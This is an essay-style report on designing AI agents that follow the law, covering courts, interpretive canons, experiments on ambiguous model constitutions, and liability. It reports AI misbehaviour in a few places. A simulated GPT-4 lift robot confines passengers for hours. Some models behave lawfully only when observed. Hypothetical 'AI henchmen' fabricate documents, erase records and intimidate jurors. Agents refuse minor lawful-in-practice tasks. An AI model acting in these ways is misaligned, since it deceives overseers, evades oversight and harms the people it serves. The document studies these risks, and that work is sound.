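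Extra approvals also block lawful orders. If each office wrongly rejects 10% of lawful requests, about 27% will fail to get all three approvals. That rate may be acceptable for deploying troops at home but not for paying pensions. Approval from congressional leaders of both parties would be more independent of the president, but it might be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision.

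For the most serious acts, an agent could require a court order. The government already needs one for much of its surveillance. Under a 1978 statute, it must generally persuade a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap first and apply to the court within seven days. The judge hears only the government's side, but she does not work for the president and he cannot fire her.

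That system also shows why building the requirement into the agent could matter. After September 11, the Bush administration ran a surveillance programme without the special court's orders, relying on an OLC memo that said the president could do so. National Security Agency staff carried it out. An agent that required a verified court order would not have started the wiretaps, regardless of the OLC memo.

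The same requirement would stop General Rennick's corps until a judge agreed. It would also stop a lawful deployment if the judges were out of reach or under attack. A designer would therefore need an emergency exception, and a plotter would claim an emergency to use it. The exception could be narrow. For example, it might let the corps protect the Capitol's entrances for a few hours at the request of Congress's own officers, but not let it enter the building, jam communications or disperse a crowd. A judge could then decide whether the troops should stay.

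## The view that an agent should copy the courts' methods of interpretation

Judges in the same legal system tend to read statutes in similar ways. They start with the words, look at earlier decisions, and use rules of thumb called canons of construction when the wording is unclear. Under one canon, for example, judges take a list in a statute to exclude anything not listed. Lawyers can often tell a client what a new statute means before any court has ruled on it, partly because they know how judges will read it.

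Some researchers want AI models to use the methods of interpretation that courts use. An agent would still reach its own reading of the law, but it would use a method that other people know and that rules some readings out. That might make strange and convenient readings rarer, and agents from different companies might agree more often about the same statute. But using a court's methods wouldn't necessarily give an agent any of a court's authority.

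### A lift under Asimov's laws

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues illustrate the problem of ambiguous rules by telling OpenAI's GPT-4 to act as a robot that operates a lift and obeys Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First. In the scenario, a passenger has told the robot that a deadly virus is spreading and that the government has ordered everyone to stay where they are. A couple who seem not to know this then get in and insist on going to the lobby.

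GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the lift where it was. Its output described this as a form of imprisonment, which might itself count as harm, but rated going outside as worse. It kept the doors shut after eight simulated hours, when the couple had shouted for help, and again after sixteen, when one of them was crying, though it now suggested telling the building's management. He et al. report that it eventually let the couple out, on the grounds that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good.

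The wording of the First Law never changed, but the couple's freedom depended on what the model counted as harm, how it weighed one harm against another, and how much it relied on a passenger's account of the lockdown. A human lift operator who did the same would soon have to answer to the police or a court.

### What legal systems have that training lacks

Constitutional AI, which He and colleagues use as a comparison, is Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. A model drafts answers, a copy of it criticises each draft in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises the draft. The developer then trains a model on the revised answers. In a second phase, a model picks which of two answers better fits a randomly chosen principle, and these choices become the reward for further training.

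Writing the principles resembles legislation, criticising and comparing answers resembles judging, and changing the model's weights resembles enforcement. The model interprets the principles at the judging stage. If it takes "harm" to mean only physical injury in one comparison and includes hurt feelings in the next, the training rewards inconsistent behaviour.

Legal systems don't eliminate ambiguity either. Legislators sometimes choose vague words to win votes or to leave room for events they can't foresee. But there are several ways to contain the ambiguity. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, and legislatures amend laws that turn out to be unclear. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. Precedent and the canons limit how a judge can read a law, and appeal courts correct judges who go too far. He and colleagues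 argue that training on written principles has no comparable safeguards. It also leaves no equivalent of legislative history, the record of debates and drafts that can help courts work out what lawmakers meant.

### Measuring disagreement

To see how much ambiguity matters, the researchers reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as rules that a response must satisfy. They drew 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether ChatGPT's response in each conversation complied with a given rule, answering only yes or no, with a confidence score.

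They measured disagreement by entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers split evenly. If a share *p* of the panel answers yes, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). In a panel of five, a four-to-one split scores −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72, and a three-to-two split scores about 0.97. A rule's score is the average entropy over all the conversations. If four out of ten conversations get unanimous answers, four split the panel four to one and two split it three to two, the score is (4 × 0 + 4 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.97) / 10, or about 0.48.

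Without guidance on interpretation, the models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The most disputed rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The panel was unanimous on it in only 6% of conversations. The average entropy was 0.81, which implies that the panel split three to two in roughly half of the conversations.

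Some of this disagreement may come from the rewording. Anthropic's original principles were written for choosing the better of two responses. As a requirement for every response, the equality rule makes little sense when someone has asked for a recipe, and the models may have differed over whether a response that never mentions equality breaks it. A court would first ask whether the rule applied. Constitutional AI has no explicit step for this, as He and colleagues note.

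### Telling the models how to read

The first remedy was to prescribe a method. The researchers wrote twelve interpretive strategies based on *Reading Law* (2012), a treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. A "narrow" strategy followed textualism, and a "broad" one followed purposivism. The other ten came from individual canons, such as the rule that every word in a text should add something to its meaning. The researchers then tested each strategy on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, telling all five models to use the same strategy each time.

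| Rule, shortened | Entropy with no strategy | Lowest entropy with a strategy | Highest entropy with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (treat what a list omits as excluded) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (give every word a meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (treat what a list omits as excluded) | 0.67 (don't stretch the text to cases it omits) |
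| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, tied with reading the parts as compatible) | 0.55 (treat what a list omits as excluded) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (read the parts as compatible) | 0.57 (give a repeated word the same meaning) |

The best strategy for each rule reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. A developer could expect a somewhat smaller reduction, because the researchers identified the best of twelve strategies after seeing the results. No strategy was best for every rule, and a poor choice could leave disagreement unchanged or slightly higher. Treating omissions as exclusions worked best for the equality rule and worst for the rule about assumptions.

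Leaving out the method of interpretation also affects the answer. Where the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite answers, all five models tended to give the broad strategy's answer if they had no instructions on how to read the rule. But this varied by rule, and most of the models read a rule against toxic, racist and sexist responses narrowly and a rule about reducing existential risk broadly.

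### Rewriting the rules

The other remedy was to change the rule instead of the interpreters. A single Qwen model played twelve interpreters, each applying one of the twelve strategies, and a smaller Qwen model rewrote five rules on which those interpreters disagreed. In one version, the smaller model produced ten rewrites at a time and the researchers kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward based on agreement among the interpreters and 20% on staying close to the original wording.

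The best rewrites reduced disagreement by between 72% and 95% on the 5,000 conversations kept out of the rewriting process. For example, "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" became a rule to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. With twelve interpreters, an entropy of 0.413 is equivalent to one dissenter in every conversation, and 0.033 to one dissenter in about 8% of conversations. These gains look much larger than those from prescribing a strategy, but the two experiments used different rules, and one model following twelve prompts may be easier to reconcile than five models with different training.

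A rewrite can also produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The selected rewrite prohibited responses that "promote or condone" them. A recipe for bread does nothing to oppose torture, so the interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it satisfied the original, but it clearly satisfies the rewrite. Seven people checked the rewrites for changes in meaning. Most thought this one mostly kept the original meaning, but their scores were mixed.

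One rewrite from the version without reinforcement learning turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters of any school can agree on whether a response contains a song, but the rewrite lost the rule's original purpose. The human checkers rejected it, and He and colleagues conclude that people need to review the rules at the end of the process. They also acknowledge that making a rule more consistent does not guarantee that it still does what its author intended.

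Rewriting is less useful for an agent that follows actual law, because the agent's developer cannot amend a statute. Suppose a developer replaced "cruel and unusual punishments" in a prison agent's instructions with "do not withhold treatment that a doctor has prescribed". Agents would agree far more often about what the rule required, but the new rule would no longer forbid starving prisoners. Government agencies can write detailed rules under broad statutes because the legislature gives them that power, and courts can strike down rules that exceed it. Rewriting might be more useful to a legislature, which could test a draft law on a panel of models and fix the wording before voting.

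### Which theory of judging to copy

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, looks more closely at the reasoning developers might copy. He argues that jurisprudence, the study of what law is and how judges should decide cases, has the same structure as AI alignment. A judge extends past decisions to a new case, and a model extends patterns in its training data to a new request. In both fields, people try to control in advance how a powerful decision-maker will handle situations nobody foresaw.

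Caputo compares Constitutional AI with Dworkin's theory of how judges should decide hard cases. Dworkin's judge first discards any reading that doesn't fit past decisions, then chooses the remaining one that shows the law in its best moral light. Similarly, a model learns patterns from large amounts of text, and its constitution then favours some of its possible responses over others. But a word such as "justice" isn't enough to determine what the model should do when justice conflicts with other principles. Caputo therefore proposes giving models higher-order principles for resolving conflicts. One of Dworkin's examples of such a principle is that political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, except when serious constitutional rights are at stake.

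The other theory comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks lawyers mostly reason by analogy from one case to another. On this view, people who disagree about justice in general can still agree that two cases deserve the same result. A team at the University of Washington has applied the idea to AI. They collected legal questions from Reddit and asked legal experts which facts would change the best response. In a question about a mobile game company, for instance, it might matter that many of the players were children. A model then wrote variations on each question, and members of the public judged possible responses to them. When Caputo wrote, the team had not yet used these cases to train a language model.

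Caputo would combine the two approaches. People would first agree on principles and then show what they meant by deciding cases under them. Models would treat those decisions as precedents. This should make a model's behaviour easier to predict, because its developers could look at the decisions as well as at how it understands the word "fairness" from its training data.

Both theories still leave a good deal to the individual judge. Dworkin accepted that each judge would rely on "a fairly individualized working conception of law". Sunstein accepts that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a lawyer needs a standard from outside the cases to decide which similarities matter. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Holmes upheld Virginia's forced sterilisation of a young woman whom the state called feeble-minded, and compared it with compulsory vaccination. Sunstein objects that Holmes was really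 reasoning from a broad idea of public welfare, which he did not test against other precedents. But the practice of reasoning from cases did not stop Holmes, and seven other justices joined his opinion.

Kolt and colleagues, who also favour borrowing lawyers' methods, leave the choice of method open. The options they list include textualism, purposivism and originalism, which reads a text as people understood it when it was adopted. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system instructed to "respect privacy" to find out, from public information, who runs some anonymous social media accounts. They suggest that the system consult similar past cases and consider the purpose of the instruction. That would probably lead it to refuse, since the instruction seems meant to protect people like the account holders. A textualist, also following a recognised legal method, might reply that information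 anyone can look up isn't private, and help the user.

### Why a shared method does not settle disputes

Agreeing on a method would not settle every dispute, because people would still have to interpret the method. Caputo quotes Hart's remark that canons are general rules in general words, and so cannot "provide for their own interpretation". Anyone applying the canon about lists, for example, still has to decide whether a list is meant to be complete.

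The case of the fisherman whose crew threw undersized fish overboard shows how this works among expert judges. The justices who sided with him relied on canons, reasoning that a word takes some of its meaning from the words around it, so a "tangible object" in a list with "record" and "document" must be something that stores information. If the phrase covered every object, Congress would not have needed to mention records and documents. The four dissenters replied that canons are meant to resolve ambiguity, not to create it. One of them was Scalia, who had co-written the book from which He et al. took their strategies.

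Judges also disagree about precedent. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Supreme Court's majority said that following precedent is a norm but not an "inexorable command". The dissenters accused the majority of abandoning precedent altogether.

The experiment with the five models supports the same conclusion. If a strategy determined the answer, models that followed it perfectly would never disagree, and the entropy would be zero. Even with the best strategy for each rule, the entropy stayed between 0.40 and 0.57. The models may have applied the strategies badly, since they were mid-sized open models, much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But if the phrase "a desire solely for humanity's benefit" has no precise meaning, a stronger model can't find one.

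Complete agreement among models would not show that a reading was right either. A developer can get it easily by running a thousand copies of one model with the randomness turned off. If the first copy wrongly concludes that a warden may stop a prisoner's medicine, the other 999 will agree. Agreement among models from different companies is better evidence, but those models learn from much of the same text and may share its mistakes.

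Authority is separate from consistency and correctness. A hundred law professors can't evict a tenant, even if they all agree that she has to leave. If a trial judge orders her to leave after misapplying a canon of interpretation, the ruling binds her until a higher court reverses it.

Someone also has to choose the canons. If the developer does, it makes a legal decision for everyone the agent deals with. It might pick whichever canon produced the most agreement for each rule, which seems a natural use of the experiment's results. But a judge who read one statute by its words and the next by its purpose, for no better reason, would face accusations of choosing the method to suit the result. A legislature would be a more legitimate source, and many legislatures already tell courts how to read their statutes. Britain's Interpretation Act 1978, for example, says that words in the singular include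 the plural unless the contrary intention appears. A legislature could extend such rules to agents, and the rules would then carry its authority.

### Reasons that an outsider can check

A defender of this approach can accept that using the courts' methods gives an agent no authority and still want agents to use them, because they make an agent's decisions easier for someone else to review. Suppose a housing agent refuses to treat a houseboat as a "dwelling". If it reports only that the tenant has no legal protection, she has little to challenge. If it explains that it used the ordinary meaning of "dwelling", her lawyer can point out that the statute defines the word to include boats. A judge could check the same step without reconstructing how the model works. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to justify high-stakes decisions and actions that could violate people's legal rights.

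Disagreement among models could also help decide which cases people should review. In the benefits office whose agent makes 1,000 legal decisions a day, a panel of models might be unanimous on 940 of them. Lawyers who spend ten minutes on each case could then review the other 60 in ten hours. The time saved depends on how clear the law is. With a rule as disputed as the equality rule in the experiment, about 940 cases would go to the lawyers. This review would also miss mistakes on which all the models agree, so the office would need to check a sample of the unanimous cases and let claimants challenge any decision.

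Written reasons help a reviewer only if they reflect how the agent reached its decision, and Kolt and colleagues warn that current techniques for explaining a model's output are often unreliable. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the models gave no reasons, so the results can't show whether they picked an answer first and fitted the canon to it. A reviewer could test whether an agent does this by giving it similar cases in which the same canon favours the other side and checking whether it still applies the canon.

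Caputo's collection of precedents might give courts a more direct way to correct an agent. The collection could include court rulings and rank them above the cases that members of the public decided. If a judge ruled that houseboats were dwellings, the developer could add the ruling, and every agent that used the collection would have to reason from that ruling. A court could then change the agents' reading without anyone retraining the model, as long as the developer had a duty to add even the rulings it disliked.

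## The view that legal authority must stay outside the machine

In March 1717 Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, said in a sermon before King George I that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote or spoke them. He was attacking the power of the clergy. According to CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, he argued that Christ was the only lawgiver in matters of conscience, so nobody had the right to make new laws for Christians or interpret the old ones. Some of the clergy tried to take action against him in their assembly, and the king suspended the assembly.

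Legal scholars later used the remark to argue that judges make the law. Sceptics about law-following AI can apply it to developers. When an agent in a housing office applies a statute, the tenants are subject to the agent's reading of it, which comes from a company's training. Proponents can answer that the agent's authority isn't absolute, because a court can reject its reading. But a court can reject only the readings that reach it, and most never will.

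Hoadly's remark also counts against courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* notes that some people regard rule by judges, especially politically divided ones, as being as much the rule of men as a junta's decision. A sceptic who wants judges to have the last word therefore has to explain what they offer that a well-read machine doesn't, and the usual answer concerns how courts reach their decisions.

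### What a hearing adds

Philosophers usually define the rule of law by the form of the rules. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller, for example, wanted rules to be general, public, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey and applied only to future conduct. He also wanted officials to act according to them. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Waldron thinks this misses much of what people want when they demand the rule of law. Pakistanis who protested when their government tried to dismiss judges wanted independent courts, and lawyers for the prisoners at Guantanamo Bay wanted hearings.

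He therefore adds a list of procedures that a government should follow before it imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on someone. That person should have a hearing before an impartial tribunal with an independent, legally trained judge. She should have a lawyer and time to prepare. She should be able to attend, confront the witnesses against her, offer evidence and argue about what the law means. She should also hear reasons that respond to her arguments, and be able to appeal.

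Waldron would not call something a legal system if it had no courts that heard the accused. He criticises Hart for defining courts by their power to decide authoritatively whether someone has broken a rule, because a secret tribunal that never heard the accused would fit that definition. Applying a rule to a person, he writes, is "not like deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". A person has her own view of what she did and of what the rule requires, and a hearing treats her as someone able to explain herself.

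If a city let an AI agent suspend food stall licences, the agent might do well by Fuller's standards, since it would apply published rules in the same way to every stall. But a stallholder could lose her income overnight before anyone had heard her say that the inspector visited the wrong stall. The developer could add a warning, a form for evidence and written reasons, but an impartial tribunal is harder to add. Waldron describes a court as a triad, with two opposing parties and a separate official above them. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal within the law. Here the principal is the city, so however well the agent reads the hygiene code, it would be deciding a case in which it represents one of the parties.

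Proponents can reply that human officials also suspend licences first and hear appeals later. The English jurist A.V. Dicey, whom Waldron quotes, worried about officials taking over the work of courts, but he conceded that they could not handle public business if they had to follow the rules that bind a judge. Law-following design also works mainly by having agents refuse to act. An agent that refuses to jam Congress's communications does not owe a hearing to the general who ordered it, and neither would a soldier. The objection still applies to people like the stallholder, who lose something because an agent has judged the loss lawful, and to people whose payments or medicine an agent refuses to release.

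Waldron admits that hearings can also make the law less predictable. When a lawyer persuades a judge to read a statute in a new way, people who relied on the old reading may have to change their plans. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that people need predictable law to be free. A thousand agents applying one reading of a statute would be very predictable, and some businesses would gladly give up a few hearings for that predictability.

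### Building in compliance, or building in the means to object

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes two things that designers might do with law. One is "legal by design", which means building a system that automatically complies with a legal rule. In *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*, Hildebrandt (2020) breaks this into two steps. Someone chooses one unambiguous interpretation of the rule, then translates it into code. In practice the steps often merge, which hides the act of interpretation.

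Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that writing a legal rule into code folds enacting, interpreting and applying it "into one stroke". Constitutional systems divide this work among separate bodies and give courts the last word on what the law means. One of her examples is a contract that requires a truck driver to deliver within a reasonable time. To automate the contract, a programmer has to decide beforehand what counts as reasonable and which data will show it. If the programmer forgot about road closures, the system might treat a driver delayed by one as in breach, though a court would have considered the closure.

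In *Legal Protection by Design*, Hildebrandt calls "legal by design" an oxymoron. People can disobey a law, and she thinks a rule nobody can disobey is "not law but discipline or administration". Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, discuss a similar idea from the British scholar Roger Brownsword, whose example is golf carts kept on a set path by satellite controls. The golfer neither obeys nor disobeys a rule about the grass, because the cart won't drive onto it. On this view, an AI agent's refusal is a barrier and not a legal decision. A judge who ruled against the golfer would have to say what the rule required and why, and the golfer could appeal. With the cart, he can only try to get around the controls or ask someone to change them.

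Hildebrandt's alternative is "legal protection by design". A democratic process should decide what designers build in, and anyone subject to the result should be able to contest its application in court. She finds early examples in the GDPR, which requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data before starting them and gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Hildebrandt also asks whether a decision signed by an official is still automated in substance if the official doesn't understand the software or has no power to depart from its output.

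She also separates explaining a decision from justifying it. If a claimant learns that the system rejected her because her rent was above a certain figure, she has an explanation. To justify the decision, the office would have to show that the law allows it to use that figure. The explanation is useful because it gives the claimant something to challenge when she demands the justification.

Much of this criticism is aimed at formal code. A language model could take an unforeseen road closure into account, but its interpretation is even harder to see, because no line of its code defines a "reasonable time" as six hours.

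Proponents can also point out that a law-following agent leaves its principal free to disobey. Ződi and Bódig hold that guidance is normative only if people still have a practicable way not to comply, and they warn against exaggerating how far code has changed the nature of law. If an agent refuses to send an unlawful eviction notice, the landlord can write it himself and face the consequences. But if an agent refuses to pay a tenant's housing benefit, she can't pay herself from the council's account. It is fair to call a refusal a barrier when the agent controls something a person needs and no human can provide it instead. A right to object matters most in these cases, which will become more common as agents replace staff.

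### Agents that only appear to comply

Other critics accept legal duties for machines but doubt that anyone can make those duties work. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, the independent researcher Katalina Hernandez Delgado argues that entities with duties but no legal personhood already exist. A Spanish investment fund isn't a legal person, but it has a tax number and its own assets, and people can sue it in its own name. It can't operate until a regulator authorises it. British authorised unit trusts are similar. A state could treat an AI agent the same way, with money set aside for damages and a regulator able to withdraw its permission to operate.

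Hernandez Delgado mainly objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that developers can instil respect for law more easily than ethical values. An agent trained on the letter of the law may look for the nearest harmful act that the wording allows. If the developer wants it to follow the spirit of the law instead, the agent has to judge what the law is for, which she thinks brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid.

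She also worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully while someone is testing it and stops when oversight weakens. Some models have already behaved differently when they appeared to be unobserved. Even if an agent isn't pretending, a test can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent breaks the law in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no violations. If copies of the agent then carry out ten million tasks a day, they will break the law about 1,000 times a day.

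Hernandez Delgado would therefore certify agents repeatedly instead of testing them once before release. The tests would measure whether an agent refuses illegal requests, gives sound legal reasons, keeps refusing throughout long conversations and still accepts lawful requests. Developers would repeat them after retraining an agent or giving it new tools, and somebody would monitor the agent in use. She compares this to how legal systems treat people. Schools and families encourage citizens to obey the law, but the state still plans for some of them to break it.

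O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this. They write that agents will not follow the law by default and that current training methods frequently fail. Their argument that law is more tractable than ethics mainly concerns how easily people can assess the results, not training. They can also answer the point about the spirit of the law. Judges often ask what a statute is for, and look for the answer in its text and history instead of consulting their own values alone. Judges still disagree, as they did about the fisherman's undersized catch, but their disputes are narrower than disputes about ethics in general.

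These replies do not resolve the worry about performative compliance. An agent that obeys the law only when observed is still an AI henchman, even if it has passed a test. Certification could make matters worse if developers could use it in court as proof of reasonable care after their agents had harmed someone. Hernandez Delgado warns that the framework could become "a liability tool that rewards the simulation" of lawful behaviour.

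### Software controls instead of legal duties

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would not impose legal duties on AI agents. The law of agency disciplines human agents through incentives and penalties, and they see little point in applying those to software. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and ask what engineering would prevent each one.

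Part of Desai and Riedl's answer is the API, an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. They discuss the worry that an agent told to buy dinner might order a thousand pizzas. A restaurant could set its server to reject any order for more than twenty, however the agent came to place it. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest, concerns they find missing from computer science's theory of agents. Agents would also explain their actions so that users could prevent or reverse mistakes.

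Software controls are a strong alternative for shopping and similar tasks. A limit on the restaurant's server doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of contract law, and an agent can't get past it by behaving well during testing. But the restaurant sets that limit to protect itself from huge orders that nobody will collect, whereas in government one body often runs both the agent and the server. If the heads of a tax authority want to audit their political opponents, they won't set its database to reject the request. An agent that operates websites through a browser may also avoid the API. So software controls could make law-following design unnecessary for much private commerce, but not for the government uses that worry O'Keefe and colleagues most.

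The law of war offers a precedent for regulating the people who use a machine more than the machine itself. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report that the law of war mostly governs how states use weapons. It bans a few because of their design, such as biological weapons, whose effects can't be limited to soldiers. A state following this pattern would hold commanders responsible for when and where they used AI agents.

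Some legal judgments in war are also very hard to reduce to a formula, such as weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. A weapon that wrongly refuses a lawful target can also endanger the troops who rely on it. Both problems favour having a human make the contested decisions. The proceedings suggest that design rules would best suit cases where rules about use can't ensure compliance, which may be common with agents that act with little supervision.

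### Who answers for a "legal actor"

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada in effect argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him.

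Participants in several discussions at the workshop on law-following AI raised a similar concern. O'Keefe and colleagues report their fear that calling agents "legal actors" would confuse matters and draw attention away from the companies that develop them. If a statute gave agents duties of their own, Air Canada's argument would sound less strange. These critics would rather place the duties on people and companies. Some participants thought that adapting employers' liability, or the rules that make companies answer for their staff, could give private businesses good enough incentives.

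Others doubted that liability would make companies more careful, because insurers would pay many of the claims. Insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it, and it seems to have done little to improve computer security. Few participants disputed that liability would deter machines acting as government agents less than it deters human agents.

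O'Keefe and colleagues reply that people would keep their own duties, and list some that a legislature could impose at each stage. A developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent is law-following, a company that deploys an agent might be strictly liable if it isn't, and knowingly using an unlawful agent might be an offence. They also think it would be unjust to let companies create actors with real power and no duties, when a human in the same job would have duties.

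They illustrate the weakness of later remedies with the prisoner whose warden forges a note to stop his medicine. If he loses his eyesight as a result and the warden is human, he can sue her under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The state will probably pay the damages for her. If the warden is an AI, he can't sue it because it isn't a "person" under the statute. The state then has no official's damages to pay, and it is itself immune. He has no claim against the prison staff either, because they were deceived.

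The example supports both sides. A sceptic can say the prisoner needs someone to sue, and that the legislature should make the state liable for its machines. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by AI henchmen, and remove the immunities that would block those suits. But money won't restore the man's sight, and an agent that refused to withhold the medicine would have saved his sight. A state that took both problems seriously would accept liability and also require law-following design.

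A statute could partly answer the objection that legal duties for AI agents deflect responsibility from people, by providing that an agent's breach is never a defence for its developer or user. The objection remains strong against proposals that make the agent pay from its own funds. Hernandez Delgado models this arrangement on an investment fund, whose members are not automatically liable for its debts. If an agent has a $1 million fund and causes $50 million of damage, the victims lose $49 million unless they can also sue the people behind it.

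Some workshop participants, by contrast, objected that a court couldn't fairly decide whether an agent had broken a duty unless the agent had rights such as legal counsel and an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this seems correct, though they expect agents to need far fewer rights than people. The concession makes the critics' preferred route look simpler. To decide whether a machine broke the law, a court can put its developer or user on trial, and a company already has lawyers, a right of appeal and a reason to defend itself.

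### Laws that nobody expected everyone to obey

In 2015, police in Overton, Texas, closed a lemonade stand that two young sisters had opened without a permit. The story made national news, and in 2019 Texas stopped local authorities from requiring permits for children's lemonade stands. Permit rules like Overton's had caused little trouble because officials rarely applied them to children.

If the girls' parents had asked a law-following agent to design posters for the lemonade stand, it might have refused. Participants at the workshop compared automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law, as with speed limits. Rarely enforced GDPR rules raise the same concern. Legislators may write a rule broadly because they trust officials to ignore harmless breaches, and an agent that always complies removes that discretion. Newspapers are also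 less likely to report an agent's refusal than a police officer closing a lemonade stand, so legislators may not learn that the rule needs changing.

The legal risk threshold deals with uncertainty about the law, so it doesn't help here. Selling lemonade without a permit was almost certainly illegal, and an agent with any ordinary threshold would have refused. O'Keefe and colleagues have a better answer, which is to require agents to follow only the most important laws. Hardly anyone wants officials to have discretion over whether to enforce the law against murder. For less important laws, an agent could warn its principal that an act is illegal and let him decide. A person would still make the choice, and the police could still enforce the law if they thought it worthwhile.

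Selective enforcement lets police use a rarely enforced rule against people they dislike. O'Keefe and colleagues add that if the state could trust AI agents to obey the law, it would have less reason to investigate and search the people who use them. These are good arguments for reliable compliance with serious laws, but they don't justify applying every neglected rule to the letter. Someone also has to decide which laws agents must follow strictly, and if a developer decides, it takes over discretion that now belongs to police, prosecutors and regulators.

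### What courts need from agents

A sceptic who wants courts to keep the last word has to consider that courts depend on records, witnesses and people who obey orders. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how an AI henchman could undermine all of these. It could erase its memory, fabricate documents and hide its crimes even from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. It would have no reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence. It might also bribe or threaten jurors. If a state left its AI agents without legal constraints, judges would have much less evidence to work with.

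The sceptics' position therefore supports building some law-following into AI agents. At a minimum, agents should preserve evidence, tell courts the truth, carry out court orders and avoid interfering with judges and jurors. These duties require some interpretation, but an agent rarely has to settle what a contested statute means to know that it must not delete records a court has demanded.

Whether an agent should refuse anything else on legal grounds depends partly on whether a court could later undo the harm done while people wait for a ruling. A tenant can wait a month for a ruling on a disputed late fee, because a court can order the landlord to return the money. A court can't reverse an assassination, so an agent that left the legal question to judges would have helped commit the crime before they could hear the case.

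## How accurate, stable and law-abiding models are

Every design for a law-following agent depends on testable assumptions about models. An agent that interprets statutes has to interpret them correctly, and one that forecasts rulings has to accurately predict how judges rule. Any law-following agent also has to apply its legal conclusions while working on another task, such as building a website or trading shares. Models change so fast that scores from before 2026 are mostly out of date, and even the 2026 studies often used models that developers have since replaced.

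### Exams, benchmarks and hidden contract terms

LegalBench, which lawyers and computer scientists published in 2023, is a collection of 162 short legal tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher on it than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, but by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades.

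The proceedings also give reasons to be careful with such scores. A benchmark's questions may not resemble those that come up in practice, and its answers may be out of date because the law has changed. LegalBench has been public for years, so later models' training data may include its questions. A high score on American law is also weak evidence of how well a model would handle Brazilian law.

A more basic problem is that a benchmark needs an answer key. Benchmark writers mostly keep questions on which experts agree, which makes the scoring fair but leaves out the disputes that most need a court. If a benchmark included the case of the fisherman and his undersized catch, with the majority's view as the right answer, four Supreme Court justices would get the question wrong. Suppose a benefits agent meets 1,000 legal questions a day, 950 with agreed answers and 50 in dispute. If it is right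 on 99% of the agreed questions, it will make about ten mistakes a day on those, but its score gives no estimate of how it will do on the other 50.

The law professor James Grimmelmann and two co-authors argue that no experiment can show that a model's interpretation is correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, quote this objection and try to avoid it for contracts. They took three real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated in each, and described a dispute the term would settle. In one dispute, a tea company told its supplier to expect an order for 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock it had made based on a forecast.

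Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges about 59%. Six models from 2026, each run twenty times, were right 88% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was always right, and the least accurate model, GLM 5.1, was right 70% of the time.

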